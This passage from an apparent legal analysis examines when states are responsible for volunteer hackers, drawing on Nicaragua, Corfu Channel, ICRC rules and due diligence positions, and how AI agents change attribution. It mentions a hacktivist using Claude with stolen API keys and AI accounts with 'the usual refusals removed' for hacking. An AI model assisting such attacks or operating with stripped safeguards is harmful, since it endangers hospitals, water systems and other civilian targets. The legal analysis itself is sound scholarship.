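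B's best reply is to read "operation" broadly. Haataja notes that lawyers have not settled what the word means here or how specific instructions must be. If the ministry ordered B's banks shut down for a week, a court could treat all of that week's attacks on banks as a single operation. Every bank that the volunteers' agents attacked would then fall within the order, whether or not it was on a list. This reading is reasonable for an order with a defined aim and period, but much less convincing for an order to weaken B, because the operation would then have no boundary and the Court's requirement would mean little.

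Using AI also increases the number of stray attacks. If one operation in a hundred hits someone nobody named as a target, 20,000 operations produce 200 unintended victims. If the ministry ran the agents, State A would generally be responsible for all 200. If the volunteers ran them and the ministry only posted a list, State A would be responsible only for strays that were incidental to attacks on the 50 listed targets, which is about ten of the 200 if strays are spread evenly.

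The table keeps the ministry's list at the same length, but a ministry can use AI too. If officials use a model to produce 1,000 targets instead of 50, the volunteers can aim all 20,000 attacks at listed targets, and A may be responsible for every one. The share therefore falls only if the volunteers' capacity grows faster than the ministry's output of targets.

### Does AI push volunteers away from the state or back to it?

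Fewer attacks may be attributable to states as volunteers adopt AI. Volunteers needed governments for software, training and targets, but an AI agent can supply much of the software and skill and find targets by itself. The French-speaking hacktivist who used Claude had no known state help. A government that wants its enemies harmed could publish a general call and leave the rest to its supporters, as in step 1.

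The opposite prediction is that AI will make more attacks attributable. Good AI agents are expensive to run, and a collective is easier to coordinate through one shared system than through many separate ones. If the organisers host the agents, volunteers have less choice than when they picked their own tools and read target lists on Telegram. A single update can then redirect every agent, which is much closer to effective control than a message that 300,000 people may ignore.

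Both predictions could come true in the same conflict. Suppose the ministry's central system carries out 3,000 attacks and volunteers using their own agents carry out 17,000. A would then be responsible for triple the 1,000 attacks in the table, but only 15% of the total.

Which prediction fits a particular collective depends mainly on where its agents' targets come from. If an official supplies the list of addresses, whether through a channel or a server, the attacks on them may be the state's acts even if volunteers own every machine. If volunteers or their agents find the targets, it matters little that a government gave them software. The next most important fact is who runs the agent and can stop it, because this decides whether the state is also responsible for attacks on targets that nobody named, such as hospitals. If neither fact is clear, it matters who wrote the agent's standing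 goal and its limits.

The cost of running AI models will affect who controls the attacks. If volunteers can run capable models on their own computers, they can leave a central system whenever they dislike its targets. If they need someone else's servers, whoever pays for the servers gains influence over the attacks. That could be a government, but it could also be a criminal group, a wealthy supporter or the owner of a stolen account.

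The evidence so far favours the first prediction for volunteers who use AI, but it rests on very few cases, chiefly the French-speaking hacktivist. NoName057(16) supports the second, although its software needs no AI. If a Russian state body chose the group's targets, as US agencies believe, the officials kept control and hid their role, rather than trying to avoid responsibility by keeping their distance from the attacks. A government that did the same with an AI agent would be responsible for most of what the agent did, and the injured state's main difficulty would be finding out who ran the server.

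## Does a state break the law by arming or urging on volunteers?

A ministry that gives volunteers an AI agent without naming targets is probably not responsible for the attacks they then choose to make. But handing out the agent is the ministry's own act, and so is a minister's speech urging people to hack. An injured state can complain about either without finding out who carried out a particular attack.

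An injured state has to name an obligation that the other state breached by helping or encouraging the volunteers, because no general rule makes a state an accomplice of private hackers. Article 16 of the Articles on State Responsibility covers only a state that knowingly helps another state to commit a wrong. The injured state therefore has to rely on the bans on force and intervention or, in wartime, on international humanitarian law. The International Court of Justice applied all of these to American support for the contras in Nicaragua.

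### What the United States did wrong in Nicaragua

In *Military and Paramilitary Activities* (1986), the International Court of Justice did not treat the contras' abuses as American acts, because Nicaragua had not proved effective American control. The United States still lost because of what its own officials had done. The Court held that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua. Giving them money was not in itself a use of force, but the Court held, by twelve votes to three, that training, arming and financing the contras breached the ban on intervention.

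The Court's finding on force relied on a 1970 declaration of the UN General Assembly, which forbids states to organise armed bands for incursions into another country or to take part in civil strife there. Under the declaration, support for civil strife breaches the ban on force only if the strife involves force or the threat of it. The contras fought with guns, so arming and training them met this condition. The Court said that "the mere supply of funds" was not a use of force, but gave little explanation for the difference.

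The Court's finding on intervention depended on the US government's aims. President Reagan had told Congress that the United States sought to change the Nicaraguan government's policy and behaviour. The Court concluded that the United States meant to coerce Nicaragua on matters that every state may decide for itself. The contras wanted to overthrow the government, and the Court saw no need to decide whether the United States wanted that too. A state that supports rebels can therefore commit unlawful intervention even if it does not seek to overthrow the government.

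The judgment also limits what the injured state can do in return. The United States argued that it was defending El Salvador, whose rebels had received weapons through Nicaragua. The Court held that supplying arms to rebels may be an unlawful use of force and an intervention, but is not an armed attack. A state therefore cannot respond with military force merely because another government has armed its enemies.

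Not every hostile policy is an intervention. The Court found no intervention when the United States stopped economic aid to Nicaragua, cut its sugar quota by 90% and imposed a trade embargo.

The United States was also responsible for a manual on psychological operations that it had distributed to the contras. It contained advice to "neutralize" selected judges, police officers and state security officials after gathering local people to accuse them. The CIA said the manual was meant to moderate the contras' behaviour. The Court found that the officials who issued it knew at least of allegations that the contras were violating humanitarian law, so further violations were foreseeable. It held that the United States had unlawfully encouraged such acts, but it did not attribute any killing to the United States.

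### Is an AI tool more like a rifle or like money?

The *Tallinn Manual* applies the Court's distinction to hackers. Under the manual, a state uses force if it gives an organised group malware and the training to carry out cyberattacks on another state with it, but not if it merely funds a hacktivist group.

An AI agent can write malware and teach a beginner to use it. This is the best argument for treating a ministry's supply of a hacking agent to volunteers as both arming and training them. A court would still want evidence that the agent made the group more capable, and the RAND trial of 2025 models provided little.

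How the volunteers use the help matters even more. The Court required the strife itself to involve force, so it is hard to compare a rifle to a program that floods websites, such as the DDoS tools that Russian state bodies allegedly funded for CARR and customised for NoName057(16). The answer would probably change if a GRU officer had given CARR a program for bursting water mains and shown its members how to run it.

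Other kinds of help more closely resemble the intelligence and logistics that the Court listed alongside money and weapons when it found intervention. The table compares these kinds of help for a case in which the volunteers cause serious physical damage abroad and the state wants to coerce the victim's government.

| What the state supplies | Closest parallel in Nicaragua | Likely breach by the supplier |
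|---|---|---|
| Malware, or an AI agent built for break-ins | Arms and training | Use of force and intervention |
| An ordinary paid account with an AI company | Money | Intervention |
| Computing power | Logistics | Intervention, perhaps force |
| Target data, such as stolen passwords for a water plant | Intelligence | Intervention, perhaps force |

If the volunteers only block websites for a few hours, the state that supplied them has probably not used force, and it is doubtful that its support counts as intervention. The Court dealt with armed bands trying to overthrow a government from inside the country. Supporting hackers abroad who inconvenience a bank's customers is very different, even if the supporting state hopes to change the victim's foreign policy.

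A paid AI account is the hardest item in the table to classify. Like money, it can serve almost any purpose, and the group could have bought it with a cash grant. But an account that the state has set up for hacking, with instructions for breaking into industrial systems and the usual refusals removed, is much less like money. It is closer to the agent in the first row, even if a private company trained the underlying model.

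A government could object that general-purpose AI has mostly lawful uses. Students write essays with the same model that a hacker uses to find a flaw in a server. If supplying it counted as arming, a state that paid for its citizens' AI accounts could be using force whenever one of them used an account to attack a foreign power plant.

The objection is convincing when a government offers AI to the public at large, but much weaker when an intelligence officer buys accounts for a group that is already attacking foreign water systems. For the manual, the Court asked whether unlawful acts by its recipients were likely or foreseeable. The same test would distinguish a school programme from a gift to CARR, with no need to count a model's lawful uses.

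The Court also considered who receives humanitarian aid. It said that providing food and medicine is not intervention if they go to everyone in need, not only to the contras and their dependents. AI accounts are not humanitarian aid, but a state that supplies them only to one side's fighters also shows its purpose.

The rules on force and intervention matter less for Ukraine. The Court rejected the American plea of self-defence because El Salvador had not suffered an armed attack, but Russia plainly attacked Ukraine. Ukraine may therefore arm volunteers against Russia in self-defence, if doing so is necessary and proportionate. But self-defence does not excuse a breach of humanitarian law, which binds both invader and defender.

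### The duty to ensure respect for the laws of war

In common Article 1 of the four Geneva Conventions of 1949, states promise "to respect and to ensure respect" for the Conventions. Additional Protocol I repeats the promise. The International Court of Justice held in 1986 that the duty also follows from general principles of humanitarian law.

Common Article 1 forbids states to encourage or assist violations. The Court applied this duty to American dealings with foreigners fighting in Nicaragua, so it also covers conduct outside a state's own territory. If Ukraine urged the Canadian web developer of the earlier example to attack a protected target, it could breach the duty even though the developer never left Canada. In Rodenhäuser's view, a state also unlawfully encourages volunteers when it gives them information or tools, including software, for operations against civilian targets, even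 if the attacks are not attributable to the state.

This makes encouragement much easier to prove than attribution. Russia would need to show that Ukrainian officials urged people to do something that humanitarian law forbids, when some of them were likely to do it. It would not need to show that a particular hacker had read the IT Army's channel before flooding a bank with traffic. When officials post a public message to hundreds of thousands of subscribers, both what they said and how people were likely to respond are fairly clear.

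Urging volunteers to act breaches common Article 1 only if the act itself is unlawful. The contra manual advised punishing people without trial, which no government defends, but it is disputed whether a short DDoS attack on a bank violates humanitarian law. If Rodenhäuser is right that even operations below the threshold of an attack must not target civilian objects, the first IT Army list, which included three banks, was probably unlawful encouragement.

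The positive obligation in common Article 1 requires states to take steps to prevent violations by private persons under their authority, though they need not succeed. How much a state must do depends on how foreseeable and serious the violations are, what means it has, and how much influence it has over the people concerned. In the example, Canada has authority over the developer and can prosecute. Ukraine cannot arrest anyone in Toronto, but it can post the rules in the same channel as the targets.

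A government can begin by telling its citizens not to take part. In 2003, before the invasion of Iraq, a US agency warned "patriotic hackers" that their attacks were crimes and that the government did not condone them. Rodenhäuser argues that a government that does not discourage volunteers must teach them the rules and demand that they obey. He suggests public statements by political and military leaders, model codes of conduct, videos, apps and lessons in engineering schools. According to the International Committee of the Red Cross's *From hackers to tech companies* (2025), volunteers must also inform themselves about the limits.

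States must prosecute war crimes and suppress lesser violations of humanitarian law, for which administrative or disciplinary measures may be enough. A law that lets citizens hack the enemy without requiring them to respect humanitarian law would be hard to reconcile with these duties, as would a policy of ignoring violations against the other side. Chatham House notes that Russia and Ukraine both have these duties and have both encouraged civilians to take part in the fighting online.

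In *International Humanitarian Law and the Growing Involvement of Civilians in Cyber Operations*, a 2025 report by the ICRC and the Geneva Academy, Greipl, D'Cunha and colleagues argue that a warring party must at least warn civilians about the consequences of what it encourages them to do. One consequence is that civilians lose their protection against attack while they directly participate in hostilities. Disrupting an army's communications can count as direct participation. An operation against a civilian target usually counts only if the hacker can expect it to cause death, injury or destruction. A volunteer who attacks only military systems may therefore run a greater risk of a lawful military strike than one who floods a bank's website with traffic.

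### Eight rules for hackers and four duties for states

In October 2023 two ICRC advisers, Rodenhäuser and Mauro Vignati, published a short list of rules for civilian hackers in armed conflicts. The rules in ICRC (2023) come from existing law, which the advisers put into plain language:

1. Do not direct cyberattacks against civilian objects.
2. Do not use malware that spreads by itself and damages military and civilian systems indiscriminately.
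3. When attacking a military target, do everything feasible to limit the effects on civilians.
4. Do not conduct any cyber operation against medical or humanitarian facilities.
5. Do not attack things that the population needs to survive, such as drinking water installations, or that can release dangerous forces, such as dams.
6. Do not threaten violence in order to terrorise civilians.
7. Do not incite others to violate humanitarian law.
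8. Follow the rules even if the enemy does not.

A volunteer who never launches an attack can still violate the seventh rule by sharing technical details in a chat channel to help others attack civilian institutions. CARR's members needed the advice in the third rule that a hacker who has entered a system should stop if they do not understand what a change might do.

The advisers also listed four obligations of states. A state is responsible for hackers who act on its instructions or under its direction or control. It must not encourage violations of humanitarian law, must take feasible steps to prevent them on its territory, and must prosecute war crimes and suppress other violations.

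Killnet and the IT Army changed their responses to the Red Cross's rules for hacktivists within days. The BBC first quoted Killnet's founder, KillMilk, as asking, "Why should I listen to the Red Cross?", according to the Kyiv Post. Computing's *Red Cross publishes hacktivist rules of engagement* reported that the IT Army had not yet decided whether to follow the rules, but that a spokesman said it already prohibited attacks on healthcare. On 6 October KillMilk announced that Killnet would comply. In the BBC's *Ukraine cyber-conflict*, KillMilk called this "the first step from Killnet to peace", and the IT Army promised to "make best efforts to follow the rules", even if they put it at a disadvantage. Other groups still refused.

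Killnet's promise had little visible effect. Two days later, after Hamas attacked Israel, the group announced DDoS attacks on all Israeli government systems (Robertson, 2023). By 11 October it was also claiming attacks on European airports, according to QuoIntelligence's *Analysis of The Red Cross' Rules Of Engagement For Hacktivists* (2023). Israel's government systems include civilian services, and an airport that carries ordinary passengers is normally a civilian object. The ICRC's definition of an "attack" includes disabling a system, though Killnet could say that blocking a website is not an attack.

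The IT Army also broke its promise by attacking banks. In June 2024 it launched a DDoS attack on Mir, Russia's national payment card system, and on several large banks and telecom companies. Ukrainska Pravda's *IT Army attacks Russian banking system, disabling Mir payment system* (2024) quoted the group's boast that its vow to take down "the enemy banking system" had not been "empty words". The outage may have been partial, since Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's IT Army disrupts key Russian online services* (2024) described the banks' services as unavailable to some users.

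Ukraine must make volunteers respect humanitarian law, yet its Ministry of Digital Transformation used social media to announce an attack on a civilian payment system, eight months after the volunteers had promised to try to follow the rules. The announcement does not prove that the ministry ordered the attack.

The Record's *'War has no rules'* reports that the Belarusian Cyber Partisans hacked the website of the Belarusian Red Cross a month before the rules appeared and accused it of helping to deport Ukrainian children. The fourth rule forbids operations against humanitarian organisations, but an organisation that takes part in deportations may not deserve that protection.

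The Lieber Institute's *One Year On* (2025) concluded that voluntary compliance was weak without penalties, though some ethical hackers had discussed the rules. It does not count attacks before and after October 2023, so the best evidence is how groups behaved after promising to comply. Killnet and the IT Army both later targeted civilian services, but this does not show whether the rules dissuaded individual members.

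### Must a state build the rules into its AI tool?

No treaty requires a state to program humanitarian law into software that it gives to civilians. The best argument for such a duty is that common Article 1 requires more of a state that has more influence over the people concerned. A ministry that designs an AI agent can foresee that untrained users will choose bad targets, and it can influence all of them through the design, including those who never read a code of conduct.

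Greipl and colleagues support part of this argument. For smartphone apps that let civilians send military information to an army, they recommend explaining the risks during download, installation and use. They also want warring parties to consider limiting children's access to hacking tools, because humanitarian law requires states to keep children out of hostilities. These proposals protect users more than victims, so a duty to block attacks on hospitals would go further.

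Building the eight rules into an agent would be a reasonable step, because some of them are easy to turn into limits. A ministry could block the addresses of known hospitals and aid organisations, prevent the agent from writing self-spreading malware and forbid it to change settings at waterworks. Deciding whether a server is military, or whether the harm to civilians would be excessive, requires judgement and information that an agent may lack. For these cases, the ministry could limit the agent to military targets that ministry lawyers have checked and make it stop when it reaches anything else.

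Such limits would not always work, and a volunteer with a copy of the model might remove them. There is still no excuse for leaving them out, because the duty requires only feasible efforts. Anthropic's replay of the Opus 4.7 incident also suggests that clear limits help.

Safeguards could, however, make a government responsible for more attacks, since a ministry that restricts its AI agent to an approved list of targets has chosen those targets. This gives governments a reason to release agents without limits. A government that did so would avoid responsibility for many of the attacks, but it would have a weak defence to a claim that it had failed to ensure respect for humanitarian law.

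A warning would not excuse a state whose tool is set up to encourage unlawful attacks. The CIA's claim that it wanted to moderate the contras did not excuse the United States, because the manual still advised them to "neutralize" officials. A ministry would face the same problem if its AI agent displayed the eight rules at the start and then suggested a list of banks to attack.

A government that only pays for volunteers' accounts with an AI company does not control the tool's design, but it can choose a service that refuses to help attack hospitals, tell the volunteers which targets the law forbids, and stop paying for anyone who attacks those targets.

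## What must a state do about hackers on its territory?

A state may have to act against hackers who launch attacks from its territory, even if it never armed, instructed or encouraged them. This duty, called due diligence, requires only a reasonable effort, so a state that makes one and still fails to stop the attacks has not breached it.

### The mines in the Corfu Channel

In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, in the strait between Albania and the Greek island of Corfu, and 44 sailors died. Britain took the case to the International Court of Justice but could not prove who had laid the mines. In 1949 the Court still held Albania responsible, because Albania had known about the minefield and had not warned the ships.

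Albania denied knowing about the mines. The Court accepted that control over territory does not by itself prove that a state knows what happens there. But it let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence, since a victim can rarely gather direct evidence on another state's territory. Albania had watched the channel closely, and naval experts found that its coastal lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines so near the shore. The Court concluded that nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge.

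The Court found that Albania had a duty to announce the minefield and warn the approaching ships. It based this duty on several general principles, including the principle that no state may knowingly let others use its territory for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

*Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), published by UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, traces due diligence to the Island of Palmas arbitration of 1928, which linked a state's authority over its territory to a duty of reasonable care towards other states. In the Trail Smelter case of 1941, over fumes drifting from Canada into the United States, a tribunal held that a state may not allow its territory to be used to cause serious injury in another. In 1980 the International Court of Justice applied similar reasoning to Iran's failure to protect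 the American embassy in Tehran.

Hackers who work through rented servers can be as hard to identify as the people who laid the mines in the Corfu Channel. The judgment in that case therefore appeals to governments that can trace an attack to a country but cannot show who ordered it.

### What Serbia should have tried

In the Bosnian Genocide case of 2007, the Court said more about how hard a state must try, when it explained why Serbia had broken its duty under the Genocide Convention to try to prevent the killings at Srebrenica.

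Under the judgment, a state must use all the means reasonably available to it. The duty begins when the state learns, or should normally have learned, of a serious risk. How much it must do depends largely on its capacity to influence the people likely to commit the crime. Yugoslavia had paid and supplied the Bosnian Serb army, and its leaders knew of the danger and did nothing. Serbia could not avoid responsibility by arguing that its efforts would have failed, because several states together might achieve what one could not. But the Court awarded no compensation, because Bosnia had not shown that the killings would have stopped if Serbia had tried.

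The Court warned that it was interpreting one treaty, not setting a rule for every duty of prevention. But governments have borrowed its idea of influence. Japan's 2021 position, reproduced in CCDCOE's *Due diligence*, applies the idea to a state that funds a group operating on its territory. If another government credibly warns that state that the group may attack critical infrastructure, Japan thinks the state must use its influence to stop the group.

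The GRU's alleged funding of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, for example, is not enough to make the group's attacks Russia's own acts, but under Japan's approach it would require Russia to do more to stop them.

### The UN norm of 2015

The UN General Assembly urged states in 2000 to eliminate safe havens for people who criminally misuse information technology. In 2015 a UN group of government experts agreed on voluntary norms for cyberspace, including that states should not knowingly let anyone use their territory for "internationally wrongful acts" by digital means. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report by consensus.

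A later group explained in 2021 that the norm applies when a state is aware of such an act or another state has notified it in good faith. The state should then take appropriate and feasible steps to detect, investigate and address the problem, but it does not have to monitor all activity on its networks.

Generally only states can commit "internationally wrongful acts", so the norm, read literally, would not cover a private volunteer. The 2015 experts addressed this elsewhere by asking states to try to ensure that non-state actors do not use their territory for such acts. The *Tallinn Manual* likewise applies due diligence to private operations that cause serious adverse consequences for another state.

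### Does the duty bind states in cyberspace?

According to Chatham House, most governments with a published position say that the duty of due diligence, which requires a state not to knowingly let its territory be used to harm other states, applies in cyberspace. The European Union and the African Union say the same in their common positions. Several governments, including the United States, Britain, Canada, Israel and New Zealand, do not accept the duty as customary law for cyberspace.

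Neither camp is uniform. Canada says that it is still studying the matter, and New Zealand that it is "not yet convinced". The United States has found no general obligation in state practice, yet declares that a state notified of harmful activity from its territory "must take reasonable steps to address such activity". On the other side, some governments have committed themselves only through a regional text. South Africa belongs to the African Union, but at a UN meeting in July 2026 it described the duty of a notified state in almost the same words as the United States, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026). It then said that its national position was still developing.

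The legal scholar Jack Kenny argues in detail against a binding rule. In Kenny's view, due diligence describes how much care another rule requires and is never a duty by itself. States have developed rules that require such care for cross-border pollution, but not for hacking. Kenny reads the Corfu Channel judgment as depending on ships' right of innocent passage, and also relies on the Court's warning in the Genocide case.

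Kenny also relies on what states have done at the UN. The government experts deliberately placed the duty among the voluntary norms, and in 2021 a working group open to all states could not agree to mention it in the main text of its report. Kenny finds no reported case of a state acting against hackers because it thought the law required this. The states with the most advanced cyber capabilities reject the rule, and even France and the Netherlands, which accept it, carry out cyber operations on other states' territory.

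Kreuzer (2024), in *The Harm Prevention Rule in Cyberspace*, by contrast, treats the duty to prevent harm to other states as a general rule of customary international law. He argues that lawyers can show that it applies to a new field partly by deducing this from existing law and partly by collecting new state practice.

The Corfu Channel judgment supports Kreuzer, because the Court listed the duty as a separate principle alongside the freedom of maritime communication. Governments also apply the ban on force to malware without first requiring state practice specific to cyber operations. The UN's description of the norms as "voluntary" is weaker evidence than Kenny suggests, because its experts wrote in 2021 that norms and existing law "sit alongside each other". France's operations abroad may violate other rules, but they do not show that France is allowed to ignore private hackers at home.

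Kenny's point about practice is stronger against detailed requirements, such as a duty to create particular cyber agencies. The better view is that a state may not knowingly ignore serious attacks from its territory. Much of what else has been suggested is still only a proposal or a national preference.

### Knowledge

A notification that identifies the servers and the time of an attack gives a government actual knowledge. States disagree on whether the duty also applies to a government that should have known. The African Union, Austria, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and others think it does. New Zealand says that if a binding duty exists, it should require actual knowledge. Ireland accepts the "should have known" standard but notes that states have not agreed on when it applies.

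Norway considers a state more likely to be at fault for overlooking publicly known, easily detected malware than for missing a sophisticated tool that nobody has seen before. Governments on both sides of the debate agree that states do not have to monitor all the traffic on their networks, so an attack coming from a country does not by itself show that its government should have noticed.

A rule that covers only hacking a government actually knew about is simpler to apply, but it gives governments a reason to avoid finding out. The wider standard, which also covers hacking a government should have known about, reduces that incentive, but injured states then have to argue about what a careful government would have seen.

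### Seriousness of the harm

Most governments that set a threshold exclude minor incidents. Denmark requires significant harm and excludes "inconveniences or minor disruptions". The Netherlands requires sufficiently serious consequences, which need not include physical damage. The Czech Republic's examples include the impairment of critical infrastructure and serious consequences for hospitals.

These thresholds exclude many volunteer DDoS attacks. Kreuzer, however, counts cumulative harm, so many small attacks from one country can together require its government to act. Adding attacks together is easier to defend here than as a justification for armed self-defence, because it requires the government only to take reasonable steps at home.

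### Capacity and reasonable steps

States differ greatly in what they can do. Kiribati told the July 2026 meeting that its three delegates between them handled the country's cybersecurity mandate, incident response and legal work. Nobody could reasonably expect Kiribati to trace an attack as quickly as Germany. Canada would probably not expect a state with limited technical means to respond to an attack it failed to detect, but would expect a response once the state knew. Austria adds that every state must build a minimum of government capacity, so a government cannot use a lack of capacity as an excuse indefinitely.

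What a state must do depends on the case. Estonia mentions issuing warnings, sharing data, investigating and prosecuting. The Netherlands would ask a country to shut down servers used in an attack, even if no one had identified the attacker. Austria thinks a state must at least inform the victim, whereas Italy says states should share information but have no general obligation to do so. In every case, the state must respect human rights, so it cannot justify arresting people for political messages by saying it was stopping hackers.

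Governments also disagree about whether a state must act before an attack. Ireland would require a state to take reasonable preventive measures if it knows of an identifiable risk that people within its jurisdiction intend to cause serious harm abroad. Norway sees no legal basis for a general duty to prevent cyber operations. A public channel that recruits attackers and lists upcoming targets comes close to the situation Ireland describes.

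### Russia and NoName057(16)

Due diligence matters for NoName057(16) if its attacks turn out not to be Russia's own acts, for example because the managers of the youth-monitoring centre CISM ran the group as a private project.

Russia would find it hard to claim it did not know about the group's attacks. Europol has named two suspected coordinators, US prosecutors have described the group's alleged ties to CISM, and the group announces its attacks publicly. Russian investigators could question the two men, examine CISM's accounts and order Russian hosting companies to disconnect any of the group's servers. They could do this under existing law, because the attacks are already crimes in Russia.

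The threshold of harm is a bigger problem for the injured states. The attacks on Danish websites before the 2025 elections interrupted services but not the vote, and Denmark's own position excludes minor disruptions. Denmark would have a better claim if it relied on the campaign as a whole, though the group spread its tens of thousands of attack commands over many countries, and a command does not necessarily cause an outage. The sabotage of the waterworks at Tureby would meet the threshold more easily, but Denmark would first have to show that the hackers worked from Russia or through systems there.

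Russia's treatment of hackers who oppose it is relevant to its capacity to act against hackers. Meduza's *Russia’s Supreme Court declares two groups behind Aeroflot hack ‘extremist organizations’* (2026) reports that on 21 July 2026 the court banned the Belarusian Cyber Partisans and the pro-Ukrainian group Silent Crow as extremist organisations, at the request of the Prosecutor General's Office. The groups had claimed a July 2025 attack on the airline Aeroflot that forced it to cancel more than 100 flights and disrupted travel for about 20,000 passengers, according to The Record's *Russia seeks extremist label for hacker groups*.

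Within a year, the Russian authorities had built a case against two loose, largely anonymous groups and outlawed them. Over the same period, Russia appears to have taken no comparable action against NoName057(16), whose alleged organisers work in Russia under their own names. Chatham House sees no sign that Russia has investigated the large amount of cybercrime that originates there, and says Russia turns a blind eye to the perpetrators.

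The ban is weaker evidence that Russia can catch hackers, because outlawing a group is much easier than finding its members, and many members of these groups may live abroad. Pozirk's *Russia brands Belarusian hacktivist group “extremist”* (2026), citing the Russian agency Interfax, reports that the ruling links the Cyber Partisans to a Belarusian regiment in the Ukrainian army and to a Ukrainian psychological operations unit. The court heard the case behind closed doors, however, so outsiders cannot check the evidence. Any government also acts faster when it is the victim. Due diligence does not require a state to pursue hackers who attack other countries as vigorously as those who attack it, but the ban makes it hard for Russia to argue that it has no means of acting against organised hackers.

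### Ukraine and the countries where its volunteers live

Ukraine is at war with Russia, so the Geneva Conventions duties discussed in the previous section govern most of what it owes Russia regarding volunteers. Due diligence matters more for what Ukraine owes countries outside the war. If an IT Army volunteer in Lviv disabled a clinic in Kazakhstan that shared a server with a Russian bank, Ukraine would have to take reasonable steps to stop the harm once it knew. In July 2026 Ukraine aligned itself with an EU statement that lists due diligence among the principles and rules that apply in cyberspace.

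Ukraine's allies are not at war with Russia, but some of their residents joined the IT Army. Suppose again that a Canadian web developer floods a Russian bank's site for a day. Canada's position is that states should act against operations with "significant harmful effects", and one day without a bank's website probably falls short of that. Canada does not have to search Telegram for residents who subscribed to the IT Army's channel, and subscribing does not prove that someone took part in an attack.

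Suppose the developer encrypts the records of a hospital in Kazan, and Russia sends Canada the developer's name, the server's address and the logs. Canada might doubt the request, because Russia calls its opponents extremists. The UN experts' condition that a notification be made in good faith allows for such doubts, but a careful government would still check the logs, since its own police can verify them. Russia's invasion would not excuse Canada from acting, because an attack on a hospital is unlawful even in a war of self-defence.

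The answer could differ if the developer disabled a Russian army supply system. International law allows other states to help Ukraine defend itself, so Canada could argue that Russia, while it is the aggressor, had no right to be free from the attack. Lawyers have not settled how far this argument covers a private person who acts without Canada's authority.

### What AI does to the duty

AI gives governments less time to act. If an attacker takes over a company's cloud systems in three hours, as a suspected ShinyHunters affiliate did, a government that learns of it the next day is too late to stop the attack, but it can still investigate, help the victim recover and try to prevent the same person from attacking again. Canada's formula, which covers ongoing or imminent operations, may not require much at that stage, whereas Ireland's would apply if the hacker was preparing another attack.

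The companies that provide AI models may know more than either government. Anthropic could see how the French-speaking hacktivist chose tasks for Claude, while the victims saw only traces on their own machines. A state does not automatically know what a company based there knows, but it does know about a hacker whom the company has reported to its police. If the company publishes a report naming the country from which a continuing campaign operates, that country's government should at least ask the company for details. If the report names neither the person nor the country, a government learns only that such attacks happen.

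AI can also spread a campaign so widely that no government sees a serious problem on its own territory. If a thousand volunteers in 40 countries each run an agent that harms small firms in the same state, each host country has about 25 people causing modest damage. Under Denmark's threshold, perhaps none of the 40 would have to act. Kreuzer's cumulative approach works only if somebody adds up the harm and tells each government about the whole campaign. In practice, that would be the injured state or an AI company.

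As detection tools improve, governments may have to know about more of the hacking on their territory. Mario Oyarzábal, a member of the International Law Commission, says in *Statement on the First Report on Due Diligence in International Law* (2026) that technological capability raises the objective threshold of what a state should know. Austria similarly describes due diligence as a standard that can change with new technology. This would apply first to states that already have the tools, since no approach requires poorer states to buy the same tools as richer ones.

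### A volunteer in A, a model in B, a hospital in C

A volunteer lives in state A and uses an AI agent from a company in state B. The agent runs on servers in B. At 06:00 it starts to break into a hospital's computers in state C, and by 09:00 it has encrypted the patients' records. C's investigators trace the traffic to the servers and notify both governments at 11:00. At 14:00 the agent starts to attack a second hospital.

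Neither A nor B has breached the duty by 11:00, unless it had earlier warnings. After that, B is better placed to act. Its officials can ask the company to find the account, close it and preserve the records, which can be done in three hours if someone is on call. The UN has a directory of national contact points that can pass on such requests. A cannot look for the volunteer until it has a name or an internet address, and B's company probably holds both.

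Under the Dutch and Norwegian positions, a state must deal with the use of networks on its territory wherever the user is, so A and B each have a duty even though the hacker is in A. If B receives a detailed notification, ignores it for a week and the agent attacks five more hospitals, B has breached its duty on any view that accepts one. Even the United States says that a notified state must take reasonable steps.

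If the company had already banned the account at 07:00, B could do little more than make sure the records survived and reached investigators. Those records may also be misleading. The French-speaking hacktivist used stolen API keys, so the payment details would have led to an innocent customer. Cancelling such keys still stops the attack, even if B does not know who the hacker is.

The case against B is weaker if the model only gives advice. Suppose the volunteer asks a chatbot in B to write malicious code, then launches it from a laptop in A. No attack traffic comes from B's networks, and B's territory has contributed only one step, much as if a website hosted there had published the same code. But if the volunteer consults the model for every decision during the break-in, B's servers help direct an ongoing operation, and it makes little sense to treat B differently because the last command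 came from a laptop in A.

B might also have to act before any attack, by requiring AI companies to look for misuse. The best basis for this duty is the law on hazardous activities. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on transboundary harm, which are separate from the Articles on State Responsibility, require a state to take all appropriate measures to prevent significant harm to others or at least reduce the risk. They cover harm through physical consequences and usually apply to activities such as running a factory. However, Norway applies due diligence to hazardous activities of any nature, including cyber operations, and Costa Rica extends the duty to prevent transboundary harm to non-physical damage.

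Israel objects that environmental rules suit a power plant, which a state can oversee, but not cyberspace, which is mostly private and decentralised. The objection is less convincing for large AI services, which are more like a power plant in that a few companies run the strongest models on their own servers, keep records and can close accounts. Still, few governments have accepted a general duty to prevent harm in cyberspace, and a state that hosts an AI company is probably not breaking international law today merely because it lacks rules on misuse.

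### The same attack with a downloaded model

If the volunteer downloads an open-weight model from a developer in B and runs it on a computer in A, the attack neither starts in B nor passes through it, and B cannot switch off the volunteer's copy. B could order the developer to remove the download page, but this would not affect copies that people already have.

| Arrangement | What A can do | What B can do |
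|---|---|---|
| The agent runs on servers in B | Find the volunteer with B's help | Close the account, preserve records, inform C |
| A chatbot in B advises, and the volunteer attacks from A | Trace the attack to the volunteer and investigate | Close the account once it knows of the misuse |
| The downloaded model runs in A | Trace the attack and seize the computer | Remove the download page, with little effect |

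The main burden then falls on A, which can no longer get evidence from the company's records. It depends on C's investigators, internet providers or the volunteer's boasting. A government that could trace a DeepSeek or Claude user through an account may find no similar record when the model runs on a private machine, and it may make a reasonable effort without identifying a suspect.

Ireland's approach might require B to act if B knew that a particular group planned to use the developer's model against C. General knowledge that some people misuse open models is a much weaker reason to hold B responsible for letting the developer publish the model, because publication is lawful in itself and serves many other users. None of the published positions clearly requires a state to stop publication.

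If the volunteer instead runs the model on a rented server in a fourth state, D, then D takes B's place and can order the hosting company to disconnect the server, although the company may not see what the model is doing. D has a duty because the server is on its territory, even though the developer is elsewhere.

### Due diligence for autonomous tools in wartime

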